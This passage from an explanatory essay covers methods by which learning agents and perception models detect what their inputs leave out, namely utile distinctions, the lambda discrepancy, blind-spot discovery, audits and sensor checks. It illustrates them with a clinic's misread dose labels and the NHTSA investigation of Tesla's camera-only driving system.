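| Right corridor | 2 | 2 | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The intervals do not overlap, so the agent splits the state and can learn a different action for each corridor. It would not split the state just because rewards varied. If a coin toss decided between 0 and 10 points whichever corridor the agent had taken, the averages might be 5.5 and 4.5, with intervals of 3.1 to 7.9 and 2.1 to 6.9. These intervals overlap, so the agent would correctly treat the variation as chance.

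The same test would work for the clinic if it recorded the true doses. The model's standard answer of 15 mg is wrong for 80 of the 125 labels from the children's ward (95% interval about 56% to 72%) and for 20 of the 875 others (about 1% to 3%). The clinic would learn that something about the children's labels matters, but not that the cause is a decimal point. If the low doses were spread evenly over the wards, the intervals would overlap and the errors would look like chance.

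McCallum also proved that failing to distinguish two situations can hurt an agent even when the right action is the same in both. In his example, two junctions look alike and the agent should turn right at both, but one leads to a much better place and is slightly farther away. An agent that cannot tell the junctions apart has no reason to take the longer path, so it goes to the worse junction.

In *Utile Distinction Hidden Markov Models*, Wierstra and Wiering (2004) point out that McCallum's original method is slow and looks back only one step. Their version predicts percepts and rewards together over longer histories. In a test maze, most runs failed to reach the target within 100 trials when they left out the rewards, but every run succeeded when the rewards had enough weight. McCallum's faster method, in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, stores raw experience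 and looks for past sequences that match the most recent one. It learned two mazes in about a twentieth of the time and solved two others that the original method had not. But it sometimes settled on a poorer route, because it has no test for separating meaningful differences from noise.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to detect hidden information by checking whether two estimates of future reward differ. In one example, an agent starts on a blue or a red square, and the colour shows whether the goal is up or down at the junction at the end of a corridor. The rest of the route looks the same in both cases. Suppose the agent has no memory, always goes up at the junction, and scores 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. One estimate averages the rewards that actually followed each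 colour, which gives 1 for blue and 0 for red. The other works backwards one observation at a time. The junction is worth 0.5 on average, so the corridor and both starting squares are also worth 0.5.

The gap of 0.5 between the estimates shows that the percepts along the way leave out something important. Allen and colleagues proved that the gap is always zero when each percept contains everything relevant to what happens next, and almost never zero in a broad class of environments where percepts leave something relevant out. Agents they trained to shrink the gap often did significantly better than agents with a single estimate, and never did worse. The gap can still disappear in special cases. For example, if the agent turned up or down at random, both estimates would be 0.5 for both colours. The method also needs a sequence of percepts, so it could not help with the clinic's labels, which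 the model reads one at a time.

### Demonstrations, corrections and audits

An expert who perceives more than the agent does can point out errors before they cause accidents. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving agent trained in a simulator without ambulances. The agent has no way to represent an ambulance, so it keeps driving when it should pull over for one. The paper calls a state a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks like that state to the agent.

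The agent can learn about blind spots from demonstrations, where it watches the expert perform the task, or from corrections, where the expert watches it and interrupts. In these experiments, the expert was a program with access to the full situation, not a person. One unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but a run of acceptable ones does not prove that the state is safe. If an action is dangerous on 5% of visits to a state, there is still a 36% chance that 20 visits in a row will go well.

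A classifier then learns to predict which other states are blind spots, so the agent can ask for help there. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. For example, an agent that cannot recognise ambulances might still learn to be careful around large vehicles.

The researchers tested this in a version of Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. Some pipes were copper and others were steel, but the agent could not tell them apart. It lost 100 points for flying high near a copper pipe. The table shows the results with an expert who tolerated minor mistakes.

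| When the agent asked for help | Share of decisions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | −316 |
| In blind spots learned from demonstrations | 23% | −186 |
| The same, after the expert reviewed each difference | 5% | −373 |
| In blind spots learned from corrections | 14% | −125 |
| Always | 100% | 13 |

Corrections worked best because they covered the dangerous positions the agent was about to enter. The demonstrating expert flew low from the start, so it never showed what to do in those positions. Without a review, the agent treated every difference from the expert as a warning, which made it cautious. The review marked the early differences as harmless, and the agent then flew high without asking. Even with corrections, the agent did far worse than with constant help.

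When the classifier was trained on feedback about randomly chosen states in another game, it scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed blind spots and false alarms. When trained on demonstrations or corrections, it scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on new states. Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider random feedback unrealistic for a person supervising an agent in action, but such feedback is much easier to arrange for a set of scans.

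People can also search for errors that a model makes with high confidence. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe a method by Lakkaraju and others that groups similar inputs into clusters and samples from several of them. It returns more often to clusters where the model has made mistakes and occasionally tries the others.

If the clinic checked 50 labels at random against the original scans, it would find about five misreadings. If it grouped the labels by ward and checked 50 from the children's ward, it would find about 32. Grouping them by the model's own representation would not help, because all 1,000 scans have the same representation.

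Even a small random check can reveal a problem. If the model misreads 10% of labels, a random sample of 30 will include at least one misreading 96% of the time. If it misreads only one in 1,000, the clinic would need to check about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of finding an error. The reviewers also need the original scans, or they will misread the same labels as the model.

### Checking the sensor itself

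A system can test its equipment without waiting for a mistake. Each morning, the clinic could scan a label it knows says 1.5 mg and send it through the usual software. If the model answers 15 mg, decimal points are getting lost somewhere on the way. The label serves the same purpose as the mandarin that Mazor's shopper sniffed. It has to be as small and faint as the real labels. Otherwise, the model may read it correctly and still misread the real ones.

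Simple measurements of an input can also catch some faults. The detector built by Miah and colleagues first checks how much an image's brightness varies, and this check caught all 4,751 blank images. The detector replaces a missing image with a black one, so the same check applies. But the check also flagged 120 real images, most of them low in contrast. A completely black image is the easiest fault to detect. Fog or glare leaves part of the scene visible, so a threshold strict enough to catch it would reject many more usable images.

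Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, requires a driver's supervision and has an alert to warn the driver when its operation is degraded. In 2021 Tesla announced that it would remove the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y and rely on cameras. Without radar, glare, fog or dust can block much of the system's view of the road at once.

The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, began investigating the system's crashes in poor visibility in October 2024. The investigation then covered about 2.4 million cars and four crashes, according to 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). By July 2026 it covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which draws on the news site Electrek. Sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras in these crashes.

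Those facts do not show where the safeguard failed. The system may not have detected that its cameras were impaired, it may have detected this too late, or the driver may not have reacted to a warning. The agency is also examining Tesla's 2024 change to the alert, which turned it from red to yellow and removed the sound. That change could make the alert less effective even if detection worked perfectly.

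On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Tesla had until 12 August to respond or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks may show what the company knew about the limits of cameras. As of late July, the case was in engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency either closes an investigation or seeks a recall.

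Radar would give the car a second sensor with different blind spots, since glare does not affect it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues make a similar point about lidar, which measures the three-dimensional shape that cameras miss but does not capture colour as they do. 快科技 cites earlier reports that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars are not enough to estimate how much radar would have helped. An estimate would also require knowing how far the cars drove in such conditions and how often cars with radar crash in the same conditions.

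### Which gaps each method catches, and when

| Method | Can catch | Misses | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second view | Missing or unrelated images, details that only one encoder loses | Details that both encoders lose | Before the answer |
| Looking again | Small print, letters inside tokens, skipped video frames | Details missing from the original file | Before the answer, if something prompts it |
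| Outcomes and audits | Any gap that affects a recorded result | Errors that nobody records or that look like chance | Usually after an error, though a supervisor may prevent harm |
| Sensor checks | Blocked or faulty sensors, losses in preprocessing | Details that the model receives but does not use | Before the answer, if the warning comes in time |

Looking again and checking a sensor usually require someone to have already thought of the gap. Disagreements between encoders and unexpected outcomes can reveal gaps nobody had thought of, but outcomes often reveal them only after someone has been harmed. The clinic could avoid some of that harm by testing the model on old labels whose correct doses it already knows before using it on patients. If the audit showed that decimal points were being lost, the clinic could enlarge the part of each new scan that shows the dose.
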